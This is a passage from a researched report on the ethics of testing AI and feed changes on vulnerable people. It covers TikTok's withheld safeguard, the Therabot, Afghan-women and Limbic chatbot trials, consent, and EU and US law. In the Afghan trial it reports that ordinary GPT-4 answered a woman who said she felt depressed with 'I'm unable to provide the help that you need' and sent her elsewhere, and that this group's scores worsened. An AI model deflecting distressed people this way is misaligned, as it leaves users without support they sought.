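A holdout of 1.5 million people would have let TikTok detect a loss of about 158,000 daily users, or 0.15% of the total. Adding another 13.5 million people let it detect losses down to about 52,000, or 0.05%. That extra precision may be worth money to a company of TikTok's size, but it doesn't benefit the people in the holdout. TikTok could also have made the estimate from the smaller group more precise by averaging over several days.

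Measuring safety would not have required 15 million people either. If 5% of users on the old version got runs of harmful videos and 4% did on the new one (these figures are also invented), a holdout of about 4,000 would be enough to detect the difference. Even in the ChatGPT example, detecting a difference in rare signs of psychosis or mania required only about 112,000 people per group. Deaths are so rare that a test might need millions of people to detect a difference, but no review board should approve a plan to count deaths while a safeguard is available.

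### When the test should have stopped

A stopping rule can protect individuals as well as the whole group. TikTok could have switched the safeguard on for any user whose feed exceeded a fixed limit, such as 30 videos about sadness or suicide in a day. The safeguard already relied on software that recognized runs of similar videos, so TikTok could probably have applied such a limit automatically. Chase would very likely have exceeded any reasonable limit. TikTok could also have ended the whole test as soon as the holdout group was clearly getting more harmful videos than other users.

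The staff's proposed seven-day maximum is a cruder protection, but it would have taken Chase out of the holdout by February 1. However, if TikTok replaced all 1.5 million members every week, the holdout would include up to 39 million people over six months, more than the original 15 million. Each would spend only a week without the safeguard, which is probably much safer if the harm comes from watching such videos for weeks.

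## Trials that asked for consent: Therabot and a chatbot for Afghan women

Researchers at Dartmouth College and Kyoto University have tested generative chatbots on people in distress who had agreed to be in a study. Both trials had weaknesses, and in one, a group of users felt worse a week later. Outsiders can find these weaknesses because the researchers published who took part, what they measured and how the groups fared. For most of the company tests, such details came out only through leaks, lawsuits or a founder's tweets.

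### How the Therabot trial worked

A Dartmouth laboratory led by Nicholas Jacobson has been developing Therabot since 2019. It is a large language model that the team trained further on therapy dialogues chosen by experts, most of them based on cognitive behavioral therapy. Unlike the original Tessa, it composes every reply. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, tested it on 210 adults in the United States between March and August 2024:

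1. The team recruited volunteers with advertisements on Meta's platforms.
2. Volunteers filled in standard questionnaires. To join, they needed significant symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder.
3. The team excluded people with active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to the registry entry, Veeva's *chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*.
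4. It sorted the rest by condition and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist.
5. For four weeks the app prompted the Therabot group daily, and they could also start conversations whenever they liked.
6. For another four weeks they kept the app but got no prompts.
7. Both groups answered the questionnaires again after four and eight weeks.

People volunteered for this trial, so they knew that Therabot was experimental, but nobody could have shown them its replies beforehand. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who was the study's first author, said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back." Someone who agrees to use a generative chatbot therefore relies heavily on the safeguards around it, and a consent form needs to describe those as carefully as the chatbot itself. It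 should also say that staff will read the conversations.

The people on the waitlist went without Therabot for eight weeks, and only about 27% of all participants were getting any other treatment. Making them wait is easier to defend than TikTok's holdout, because nobody yet knew whether Therabot worked and they had agreed to take part.

### What the staff had to do

Trained staff checked all of Therabot's replies, but only after it had sent them, according to The Mental Elf's review of the paper, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. If a reply was inappropriate, they contacted the participant to correct it. When separate software detected signs of a crisis, the app displayed a button for calling 911 or a crisis line.

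Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct Therabot, such as when it gave medical advice. That is roughly one intervention for every four of the 106 people, though some may have needed several. About 101 people used the app, sending an average of 260 messages each. If Therabot answered each message once, it sent about 26,000 replies, and staff corrected about one in 2,000. That rate is low, but it amounts to about one correction for every eight users.

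A company with a million users would struggle to provide the same supervision. At the trial's rates, those users would receive about 250 million replies in eight weeks. If each reply took ten seconds to read, the company would need more than 2,100 full-time employees just to read them. It would also have to handle about 2,500 safety concerns a day. The public might have milder symptoms than the volunteers, but it would also include the people in acute danger whom the trial excluded.

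So the trial tested Therabot together with an attentive human team, and its results don't show how safe the chatbot would be alone. Heinz said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". More than a year later, Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) still warned that, without clinician oversight, such systems can become dangerous to people in crisis.

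### How much Therabot helped

| Outcome | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (score from 0 to 27) | down 6.1 points with Therabot, 2.6 on the waitlist | down 7.9 points with Therabot, 4.2 on the waitlist |
| Anxiety, Therabot compared with waitlist | d = 0.84 (95% interval 0.38 to 1.30) | d = 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Concern about weight, Therabot compared with waitlist | d = 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | d = 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

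These effects are substantial and much larger than Tessa's, and only seven people dropped out. At eight weeks the gap in depression was 3.7 points (d of about 0.6), so a randomly chosen Therabot user had about a two-in-three chance of having improved more than a randomly chosen person on the waitlist.

Dartmouth's headline figure, a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms, sounds more impressive because it doesn't account for improvement in the waitlist group. If a fall of 7.9 points is 51%, the Therabot group started at about 15.5. A waitlist group that started at the same level would have improved by 27% without the chatbot. People often join a trial when they feel particularly bad, and many then recover somewhat even without treatment.

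As in Tessa's trial, comparison with a waitlist can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effects of getting something new, being asked about mood every day and knowing that researchers are watching. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. The trial didn't randomly assign anyone to a therapist, although Jacobson compared its results to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". Eight weeks is also too short to show whether the benefits last.

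The eating disorder results concern prevention. Dartmouth's announcement describes these participants as "diagnosed" with an eating disorder, but *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* (2026) points out that they were at high risk and did not have an established disorder. The trial therefore provides no evidence that Therabot would be safe for the people NEDA sent to Tessa.

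### Three groups of Afghan women

Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, studied women living in Afghanistan, where the Taliban have severely restricted women's education and work. In January 2024 they randomly assigned 60 women to three groups of 20. One group talked for an hour with GPT-4 without added instructions. Another talked for an hour with a "supportive listener", a version of GPT-4 instructed to be warm and nonjudgmental, use simple English, and avoid pushing women to recall traumatic memories. The third group was put on a waitlist.

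When a participant said she felt depressed, the supportive listener called reaching out "a courageous step", suggested professional help and offered to keep her company. The ordinary GPT-4 apologized, said "I'm unable to provide the help that you need", and told her to talk to somebody who could.

The women rated their anxiety and depression on a scale from 0 to 42:

| Group | Before | One week after the chat | Change |
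|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive listener | 19.65 | 17.05 | 2.60 better (p = .038) |
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 17.35 | 20.50 | 3.15 worse (p = .013) |
| Waitlist | 18.55 | 20.20 | 1.65 worse (p = .184) |

The paper's abstract reports the improvement but leaves out the deterioration in the GPT-4 group. The researchers suggest that ordinary GPT-4 made women more anxious because it showed less empathy. That could be right, since the women rated its responses as less empathic. But the GPT-4 group happened to start with the lowest scores, and scores that are unusually low by chance tend to rise on a second measurement. The GPT-4 group ended almost level with the waitlist group, and their changes differed by only 1.5 points, which chance could easily produce with 20 women in each group.

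The supportive-listener group's improvement also calls for caution, because that group started with the highest scores and part of the change may have been a return to normal. The trial suggests that a few lines of instructions to a chatbot may matter a good deal to a distressed user, and it gives researchers a reason to run a larger trial.

All 40 chats took place on one day, and the researchers measured symptoms a week later, so they could not have stopped the GPT-4 arm when scores began to rise. Afterwards they gave the waitlist group access to the supportive listener, but they don't describe offering it to the women who had got worse.

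### What the women agreed to

The consent process was much more open than in any of the company tests. Before the study, the women received information about its procedures, the research team and the university. They signed a consent form, and the chatbot asked again for permission to use their data. It was named "ChatBot" and told them at the start that it was an AI.

The researchers told participants not to disclose sensitive information, then invited them to discuss any problems they wanted to. It would be hard to follow both instructions in a study partly about domestic violence. Neither chatbot could use earlier messages from the conversation when it replied. The researchers chose this design partly for privacy and comfort, but if a woman said she was in danger, the chatbot's later replies might not take that into account.

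Participants received $20, and the recruiting agency advertised the study on its online job portal. In ten days 2,293 people registered, including 736 men, although the advertisement asked only for women. Many of them were presumably looking for income. Twenty dollars for an hour's chat and some questionnaires would be unremarkable in Kyoto, but in a country where the authorities keep women out of most work, it could persuade a woman to take a risk she would otherwise refuse. The Belmont Report calls this undue influence. Paying nothing would also have been unfair, so setting the amount required advice from someone who knew local circumstances.

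### An ethics committee 6,000 kilometers away

When researchers from one country study people in another, committees in both countries normally review the plan. Sahab and colleagues said that an Afghan review was not feasible because other countries did not recognize the Taliban government and because that government had restricted women. Asking a committee under Taliban authority could also have drawn attention to the participants. The ethics committee of Kyoto University's Graduate School of Informatics approved the study instead.

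A committee in Kyoto can use documents to check whether the consent form is honest, whether the researchers collect more data than they need, who can read the transcripts, and whether the supportive listener's instructions are sensible. It can also ask why already distressed women should get GPT-4 without those instructions.

An ethics committee in Japan would need local advice to know whether a woman can talk privately at home for an hour, whether a husband or brother checks her phone, or what would happen if someone found the conversation. The chatbot asked each woman whether she was safe, but a woman with a relative beside her may not be able to say no.

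Emergency help is another difficulty. Therabot could offer its American users a button to call 911, but Afghanistan had about one psychiatrist for every 430,000 people in 2016, so advice to see a professional was often useless. The Afghan trial's researchers monitored the chats live to make sure that each lasted at least 50 minutes, but they describe no arrangement for a clinician to step in.

Two of the researchers were Afghan, and they checked the chatbot's responses for language and cultural fit. This was valuable, but they could not independently review their own study. Kyoto's committee could have consulted Afghan women abroad, or doctors and aid workers with recent experience in the country, about privacy, payment and what to do in an emergency. These advisers would still have had no power to inspect anything in Afghanistan. A committee has stronger reasons to insist on a very small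 first stage when it can find out less about the risks.

### Larger trials and harder comparisons

The best test of whether generative AI adds anything to therapy exercises, which a waitlist comparison can't show, comes from Limbic, a British company. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, recruited 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression and randomly gave 322 of them the company's generative AI app and the other 218 a digital workbook with the same exercises. An ethics committee at University College London approved the trial, and participants gave informed consent.

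Over six weeks, the app group opened their materials 2.4 times as often as the other group and spent 3.8 times as long on them. Anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups, and adverse events did not differ. Anxiety improved more in people who chose the app's guided therapy sessions, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

Limbic's result shows that people given a chatbot can use it much more than others use a plain document, yet improve no more. That is a problem for any company that treats frequent use as a sign of benefit. The result doesn't prove that Therabot would also have failed to beat a workbook, because the two chatbots differ and Limbic's participants did not need to have a diagnosis. Limbic deserves credit for publishing a result that does little for its sales. However, the researchers call the trial preregistered, although they invited participants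 on June 5, 2024, and registered it on June 10.

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. ChatGPT is another demanding comparison, because many people who might use a therapy chatbot already have it, and a useful product ought to do better.

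*Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots in the management of depressive and anxiety symptoms* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 39 randomized trials up to October 2025. Only eight used generative chatbots. The largest of these tested a companion bot on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, with 657 young adults. Across all chatbots, the average effect on depression was small (0.31 standard deviations). It was 0.64 in people with clinical conditions and 0.07, close to nothing, in people without symptoms. The generative chatbots alone had no statistically significant effect, although eight trials may be too few to detect one.

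The review's findings on bias and safety are more troubling. Sohn and colleagues rated 35 of the 39 trials as having a high risk of bias, mainly because participants knew what they were getting and rated themselves. In 23 trials, the researchers reported no systematic safety monitoring or data on adverse events. Therabot's trial, with its 15 and 13 interventions, was not necessarily less safe than a trial that reported none, because researchers who don't look for problems will have none to report. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, found the same weakness in 21 studies of generative chatbots. Human oversight was limited, most plans for referring people in crisis were underdeveloped, and the known failures included missed suicidal thoughts. Many researchers seem to have been much better at asking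 for consent than at watching over participants.

### Where the 16% figure comes from

A 2025 review in World Psychiatry by Hua, Siddals, Ma and colleagues is often misquoted as finding that only 16% of mental health chatbots built on large language models have been through proper clinical testing. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), for example, cites the review and applies the figure to chatbot "interventions", but the 16% is not a share of interventions.

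Hua and colleagues examined 160 chatbot studies from 2020 to 2024 and sorted them into three levels. Bench tests check whether the software works, pilot studies check whether people will use it, and efficacy trials check whether symptoms improve. Across all the studies, 47% tested efficacy. Among studies of chatbots built on large language models, 16% did, and 77% were still in early validation.

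The 16% is a share of published studies, not of products. If researchers publish five papers about one chatbot and only the last is an efficacy trial, 20% of the studies are efficacy trials, even though the only chatbot has been tested. Counting studies can therefore understate the share of chatbots tested. It probably overstates it more often, because commercial apps that nobody has studied aren't counted. Nobody has a reliable list of all the chatbots that people use for emotional support, so the share with a proper trial behind them is unknown, but it is very likely below 16%. The figure is also dated, since the review stopped before the Therabot trial came out.

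Other reviews get different numbers because they count different things. *It’s Not Only Attention We Need* (2025) found that 4 of 55 papers on language models in mental health care, or 7%, had measured effects on treatment, and that only two had included diagnosed patients. But 14 of the 55 were reviews, surveys or opinion pieces, which could not have tested a chatbot. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) found three randomized trials among 27 studies, 15 of which had fewer than 50 participants and 18 of which had no control group. Good trials are rare in all these reviews.

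### Mistaking research for care

A person can read and sign a consent form and still believe everything in the study is for her own benefit. Bioethicists call this the therapeutic misconception. In a trial, researchers assign treatments at random, schedule them according to the protocol, and may end them once they have their data. Participants who don't understand this have not really agreed to the study they are in.

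Chatbots may make the mistake more likely, because a good one sounds caring. Therabot's users rated their bond with it about as highly as patients in ordinary outpatient therapy rate their bond with a therapist. They often started conversations themselves, and used it more at difficult times, such as the middle of the night. Jacobson had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend". This doesn't prove that they misunderstood the trial, since people can like a treatment and still know that it is experimental. But someone who relies on a chatbot at night may find it hard to remember that the study lasts eight weeks, or to withdraw if the chatbot makes them feel worse.

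The Afghan trial may have encouraged the misconception. Its researchers told the women that the primary goal was to support them by listening to their problems. In fact, the trial compared two chatbots and a waitlist, and one of the chatbots tended to send women elsewhere for help. A more accurate explanation would have been: "We don't know whether these programs help. A computer will assign you to one of them or to a waiting list."

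Researchers can easily check for the misconception by asking volunteers a few questions before they start, such as who decides which group they will be in, whether the chatbot might make them feel worse, and what happens when the study ends. They can then explain the study again to anyone who answers incorrectly. The chatbot could also repeat the main points every week or so, because people's understanding may change as they become attached to it.

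Paid volunteers may be less prone to this, because people who regard a study as a job are unlikely to confuse it with therapy. Limbic recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and paid £9 an hour. The OpenAI and MIT trial also paid its participants. However, paid volunteers may also use a chatbot differently from someone who is desperate for help.

### Who the trials leave out

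The volunteers in these trials were unlike the general public. About 59% of Therabot's participants had a university degree, and the researchers acknowledged that the trial may have attracted younger people who were comfortable with technology and open to AI. The Afghan women had to be literate beyond high-school level, speak English, and own a phone or computer with internet access. All were students or graduates, and none was older than 37. The researchers turned away 185 people for too little education and 184 for poor English. Women with neither the schooling nor the English are probably more isolated, and the trial did not include them.

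Researchers also exclude people deliberately, to protect them. Limbic left out anyone who reported a risk of self-harm, drank heavily, used drugs more than weekly or had recently changed psychiatric medication. These exclusions are reasonable for an early trial, and a review board would probably insist on some of them. But screening is imperfect, as Therabot's 15 safety interventions show, and once a chatbot is on sale, people it was never tested on can use it. OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania in some ChatGPT users, many of whom would not have qualified for these trials.

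Small trials can't rule out rare harm even among the people they do include. Suppose that a harm strikes a share p of users, and that none of the n people in a trial suffers it. The probability of that happening by luck is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

p = 3 ÷ n

For the 106 people in the Therabot group, the limit is 2.8%, so a harm that none of them suffered could still affect up to about one user in 36. For the 322 people who used Limbic's app, the limit is 0.9%, or one in 107. To rule out a harm that affects one user in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 people to use the chatbot without a single case. The eight generative trials in Sohn and colleagues' review had about 1,550 participants, including the control groups. The formula applies only to people like those in the trial, so these limits don't cover anyone the researchers screened out.

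If every trial excluded people at high risk, they would have to find out for themselves whether a chatbot is dangerous. A better approach is to admit them later, in small numbers and with more support. Sharp and colleagues partly did this by testing their scripted chatbot on patients waiting for treatment. A generative chatbot would need closer supervision than theirs, preferably by a clinician who approves each reply before the patient sees it. Such a trial would be slow and expensive, and some patients would decline to join. But participants would have someone looking after them, unlike people with the same condition who use a chatbot on their own.

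## Laws and bills on testing AI on the public

Whether a company must ask people before testing AI on them depends on where they live, what the product is for and whether it is already on sale. The European Union has the most detailed rules, which require informed consent for some tests of AI systems it considers high-risk. In the United States, a few states regulate research that the Common Rule doesn't cover, and a growing number regulate chatbots. The DETOUR Act, the bill that dealt most directly with experiments like Facebook's, never became law.

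### Real-world tests under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act generally does not apply to research and testing done before a system goes on the market. According to the text in AGORA, a collection of AI laws, this exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Article 60 sets the conditions for such tests of high-risk systems.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, such as many medical devices, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, which includes credit scoring and sorting emergency calls.

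A company that wants to try such a system on the public before selling it must meet a long list of conditions, which appear in full in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*. The main ones are that it must:

- write a test plan and get it approved by the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act;
- register the test in an EU database;
- get informed consent from everyone taking part;
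- protect people who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability "appropriately";
- have qualified people oversee the test;
- make sure that people can reverse or disregard what the system predicts, recommends or decides;
- finish within six months, or within a year if it first explains to the authority why it needs longer.

The plan must describe the test's aims, methods, location, participants, length and monitoring, according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason, and can ask the company to delete their data permanently.

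If a serious incident happens during the test, the company must report it and immediately reduce the danger. If it can't reduce the danger, it must suspend or end the test. This is somewhat like a stopping rule, but the company doesn't have to decide in advance how much harm would be too much. The regulator can inspect a test without warning, and the company is liable for damage under ordinary EU and national law.

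The approval step is a limited safeguard. If the regulator doesn't answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, except in countries whose law doesn't allow approval by silence. Article 60 also doesn't add an ethics review to the regulator's approval, though it keeps any that another law requires, so a test on distressed people could begin without one. The public may not hear of the test either, because only the authorities can see its entry in the database unless the company agrees to make it public.

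The condition on vulnerable people lists only age and disability. Severe depression may count as a disability, but recent bereavement and refugee status do not. The US Common Rule lists more vulnerable groups, and its wording lets a review board add others.

The condition that decisions be reversible suits some systems better than others. A hospital can overrule software that has ranked a patient as less urgent than she is, but nobody can take back a message that a suicidal person has already read.

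### What participants have to be told

Article 61 sets out the consent requirements (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*). Before the test starts, the company must explain the test's nature and aims, how long it will last, any "possible inconvenience", and the right to refuse or withdraw. It must also tell people how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded, and give them contact details and the test's registration number. The company must date and document the consent and give each participant a copy.

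The Common Rule requires researchers to describe foreseeable risks, expected benefits and alternatives, whereas Article 61 mentions only inconvenience. A regulator could still insist that consent isn't "informed" if the company hides a serious risk, but the article would be clearer if it mentioned risk.

The EU rule is also stricter about when consent can be waived. A US review board can waive it for a minimal-risk study that would otherwise be impracticable. Article 60 makes an exception only for law enforcement, when asking for consent would prevent the test. Even then, the test must have no negative effect on the participants, and their data must be deleted afterwards. A company covered by Article 60 therefore couldn't use Morris's argument that a consent request would drive people away, or the Zurich researchers' argument that it would change how people behave. Accepting general terms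 of service would not be enough either, because people must consent to the particular test.

### Which of the cases the EU rules would reach

Article 60 would cover very few of these experiments, for two reasons. The first is that it covers tests done before a system goes on the market, while Facebook, OpenAI and TikTok all experimented on products that people were already using. A big enough change might legally make a product a new system, but most A/B tests compare much smaller changes.

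The second reason is that most of these products are probably not high-risk. A peer-support tool like Koko is the hardest to classify. Drafting kind messages is not a use listed in Annex III, so the GPT-3 test would probably not have counted as high-risk. Sorting people by how much danger they are in comes closer to a listed use. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list a "mental health crisis triage chatbot" as an example of a high-risk system, meaning one that judges how urgent people's messages to emergency mental health services are. Koko also judged urgency, but it referred people to crisis services rather than being one, so a regulator could decide either way.

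Text-based companion chatbots are "not specifically classified as high-risk", according to the same draft. A companion that infers feelings from a user's voice or face could be, because the Act treats emotion recognition from biometric data (measurements of the body or behavior) as high-risk. Oddly, a smartwatch that infers from someone's heart rate that he is sad is high-risk, but a chatbot is not high-risk merely because he types that he has lost all hope.

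Article 60 would not have required TikTok to ask people before putting them in its holdout. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* notes that the draft excludes general recommender systems from the category for AI meant to influence elections, even if they sometimes recommend political content. No other category in Annex III obviously fits an entertainment feed such as TikTok's.

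A chatbot that treats depression may be a medical device. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* cites an estimate that AI medical devices are high-risk under the Act from roughly Class IIa (the second-lowest of the main EU risk classes for devices) upwards. EU device law already requires ethics review and informed consent for clinical investigations, so a European version of the Therabot trial would need both regardless of the AI Act.

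The Commission's guidelines are only a draft and would not be binding even in their final form, but they show how regulators may think about a company that avoids describing its product as medical. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that a system's intended purpose depends on its manuals, marketing and terms of service taken together. If a use is reasonably foreseeable and the company has not explicitly excluded it, the draft counts it as intended. A company that doesn't mention crisis use may therefore still fall under the rules, though it might avoid them just by adding a sentence that excludes that use.

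Two other parts of the AI Act apply to systems that are not high-risk, but neither requires companies to get people's consent before testing AI on them. One bans AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people or by exploiting their age, disability or social and economic situation. The other requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine.

### When the EU rules apply

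Article 60 of the EU AI Act became applicable on August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing the timetable for much of the rest of the Act, and the changes took effect on July 27, 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and until August 2, 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone Article 60, but widened it to cover medical devices and several other kinds of product, whose own testing laws still apply.

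Until December 2027, a company can sell a crisis triage chatbot in the EU without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. It therefore has little reason to write a test plan, wait for approval and collect consent forms when it could sell the chatbot and study the customers. The EU also postponed the rules that define "high-risk", so a company could argue that Article 60 doesn't yet cover its product. A chatbot already on the market in December 2027 will generally be exempt from the high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly.

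Companies can also test in a regulatory sandbox, where they develop a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Each EU country must have one running by August 2, 2027, either alone or with other countries. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) records that the Commission's detailed rules for sandboxes appeared on November 11, 2026. A sandbox would suit a chatbot for distressed people better than ordinary Article 60 testing, because the authority has to agree to a plan and its silence doesn't count as approval.

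### Research laws in Maryland and California

The Maryland law, which Grimmelmann invoked against Facebook, is the broader of these two state laws. It extends the federal rules to privately funded research, so a company doing research on people needs approval from a review board, and it needs those people's consent unless the board waives that requirement. Anyone may ask to see the minutes of the board's meetings, though the board can remove confidential information from them. The state's attorney general can ask a court to stop research that breaks the law.

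But Maryland's law also adopts the federal definition of research. OpenAI could argue that its A/B tests fall outside that definition because they were meant to choose a version of ChatGPT, not to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Koko would have had more trouble making that argument about its 2022 crisis trial, because its academic partners wrote up the results as a scientific paper. It is also unsettled how far the law applies when a company is based in another state and only some of the users are in Maryland.

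California's 1978 Protection of Human Subjects in Medical Experimentation Act applies only to medical experiments, including privately funded ones. Researchers must get informed consent and give each participant a copy of an "experimental subject's bill of rights". Participants can sue for damages if researchers fail to get their consent.

The Act applies only to medical experiments. These include the investigational use of a drug or device, and withholding medical treatment for reasons other than the patient's health. A trial of an unapproved therapy chatbot could qualify if the chatbot is a medical device. TikTok's holdout looks a little like withholding treatment, but a court would be unlikely to accept that a change to a video feed is medical treatment.

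### FDA and generative therapy chatbots

On November 6, 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The FDA had not authorized any such device by then. The committee considered hypothetical products, starting with a chatbot that a doctor prescribes to adults with depression, and discussed what evidence the FDA should ask for and how companies should monitor such a device after its release. The FDA doesn't have to follow the committee's advice.

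The meeting did not create a new consent rule. The FDA's existing rules still apply to clinical studies of devices, but not to wellness products or to an ordinary assistant that people happen to confide in.

The FDA's rules would have been most useful in a case like Tessa's. A manufacturer generally needs the FDA's permission before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, unless the agency has already approved a plan for that change. If the FDA had regulated Tessa as a device, Cass could hardly have added generative replies in a routine upgrade.

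### What the chatbot laws require

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy offered to the public in the state, including therapy offered through AI. Therapists may use AI for support work such as preparing notes, but not to hold therapeutic conversations with clients. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

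The Illinois law requires therapists who use AI on a recorded or transcribed session to first tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get the client's agreement. Accepting broad terms of use does not count as consent, so in this setting Illinois has rejected the argument that Facebook and Koko relied on. But the law exempts peer support, and Koko could claim that exemption. The law may also not cover general-purpose chatbots that are never presented as offering therapy.

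California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, which includes referring users to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

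SB 243 does not regulate experiments as such, so an operator can randomly assign lonely users to a warmer or colder version without telling them. But the law sets minimum requirements for every version. If an operator switched off crisis referrals for 10% of its users to see whether they stayed online longer, as TikTok did with its safeguard, the operator would probably break the law.

The law also requires operators to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. King (2025), in *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users*, told Congress that this was a possible model but did not go far enough, because safety figures should also include users' own experiences of harm. A rise in referrals is also hard to interpret, because the chatbot may have become better at noticing people in danger or may be upsetting more of them. A company could find out which by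 comparing the versions it tested, but it doesn't have to publish the comparison.

Other states have followed quickly. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, counted almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states in 2026. By the end of July, 16 states had passed one. The new laws focus overwhelmingly on emotional dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking, and ten have specific provisions for minors. Minors get this attention partly because a White House executive order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety.

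Given that focus, these laws probably contain few rules about experiments, though their wording varies. They mostly regulate what a chatbot does, whether or not the company is studying the effects. This avoids the problem Meyer raised about laws that burden only the companies that measure the effects, but it also means users still don't learn when a company is testing something on them. JCOTS found a lack of independent safety testing and incident reporting for commercial chatbots, and recommended that Virginia make companies disclose more.

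### The DETOUR Act

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, introduced the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act in April 2019. Most of the bill concerned "dark patterns", designs that trick people into choices such as giving up their data. It also contained Congress's most direct attempt to regulate experiments by online platforms.

The bill applied to online services with more than 100 million users in a 30-day period. They could not divide users into groups for behavioral or psychological experiments without each person's informed consent. The definition of consent excluded agreement to a general contract or service agreement, as well as any agreement by a child under 13. Each company would also have had to:

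1. set up an independent review board with the power to approve, change or reject its behavioral research;
2. register the board with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency;
3. tell users at least every 90 days about any experiments they had been in that were meant to increase engagement or sales;
4. disclose such experiments to the public on the same schedule.

Under the bill, Facebook would have needed consent for its mood experiment. OpenAI would probably have needed it to test HH, and users who got HH would have learned what had happened from the notice to users. The bill would also have covered TikTok's holdout, at least if TikTok wanted to study how people behaved, as the reference to daily active users suggests.

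Koko, with about two million users, would have been far too small to be covered, as would Cass and the eating disorders association. A size limit makes sense if the worry is the power of big companies, but it protects vulnerable people poorly, because they can make up almost all of a small service's users.

The bill also defined behavioral research very broadly. The definition covered the study of people's "observable actions", which could include whether they click on a blue button more often than a green one. A platform that runs thousands of such tests would have to ask users for consent so often that they would soon stop reading the requests. A better version would have required individual consent only for tests that could hurt someone, and a general notice for the rest.

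The senators reintroduced the bill in 2021 and again in 2023, but Congress did not pass it.

### The Kids Online Safety Act and the KIDS Act

Congress has come closer to passing a law on children's safety online. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), sponsored by Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal, would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors such as anxiety, depression and compulsive use. The Senate passed a version in 2024, but the House did not.

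The two chambers have since advanced different bills. Carville reports that in June 2026 the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which includes most of KOSA along with rules on AI chatbots and video games. The House left out the duty of care over concerns about free speech. On August 5, the day after the public learned of TikTok's holdout, a Senate committee voted to advance KOSA with the duty of care still in it. The chambers would have to agree on one text before either bill could become law.

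Blackburn said the duty of care would help prevent experiments like TikTok's. She is probably right about that test. A company that has built a safeguard, believes it works and withholds it from teenagers to protect its usage figures would struggle to show that it took reasonable care. The duty would do less to prevent a test like OpenAI's, in which the company did not yet know which version was harmful, and it would not protect adults.

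A less noticed part of KOSA deals with research more directly. The version the Senate passed in 2024 prohibited platforms from conducting "market or product-focused research" on users they knew to be under 13, and required a parent's verifiable consent for those under 17. If the revived bill keeps that wording, it could require a parent's permission for many A/B tests on teenagers. That would depend largely on whether courts treated a routine A/B test as product-focused research, and on what would prove that a platform knew a user's age. Because the rule would apply only to users whose age the platform knew, it would also give platforms an incentive not to find out.

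### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who and what it covers | Consent or review | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | Companies testing high-risk AI on people before it goes on sale | Informed consent; approval by a regulator | Not most chatbots or feeds; not products already on sale |
| Maryland research law (2002) | Anyone doing research on people | Federal consent and review rules | Companies can argue that a product test isn't research |
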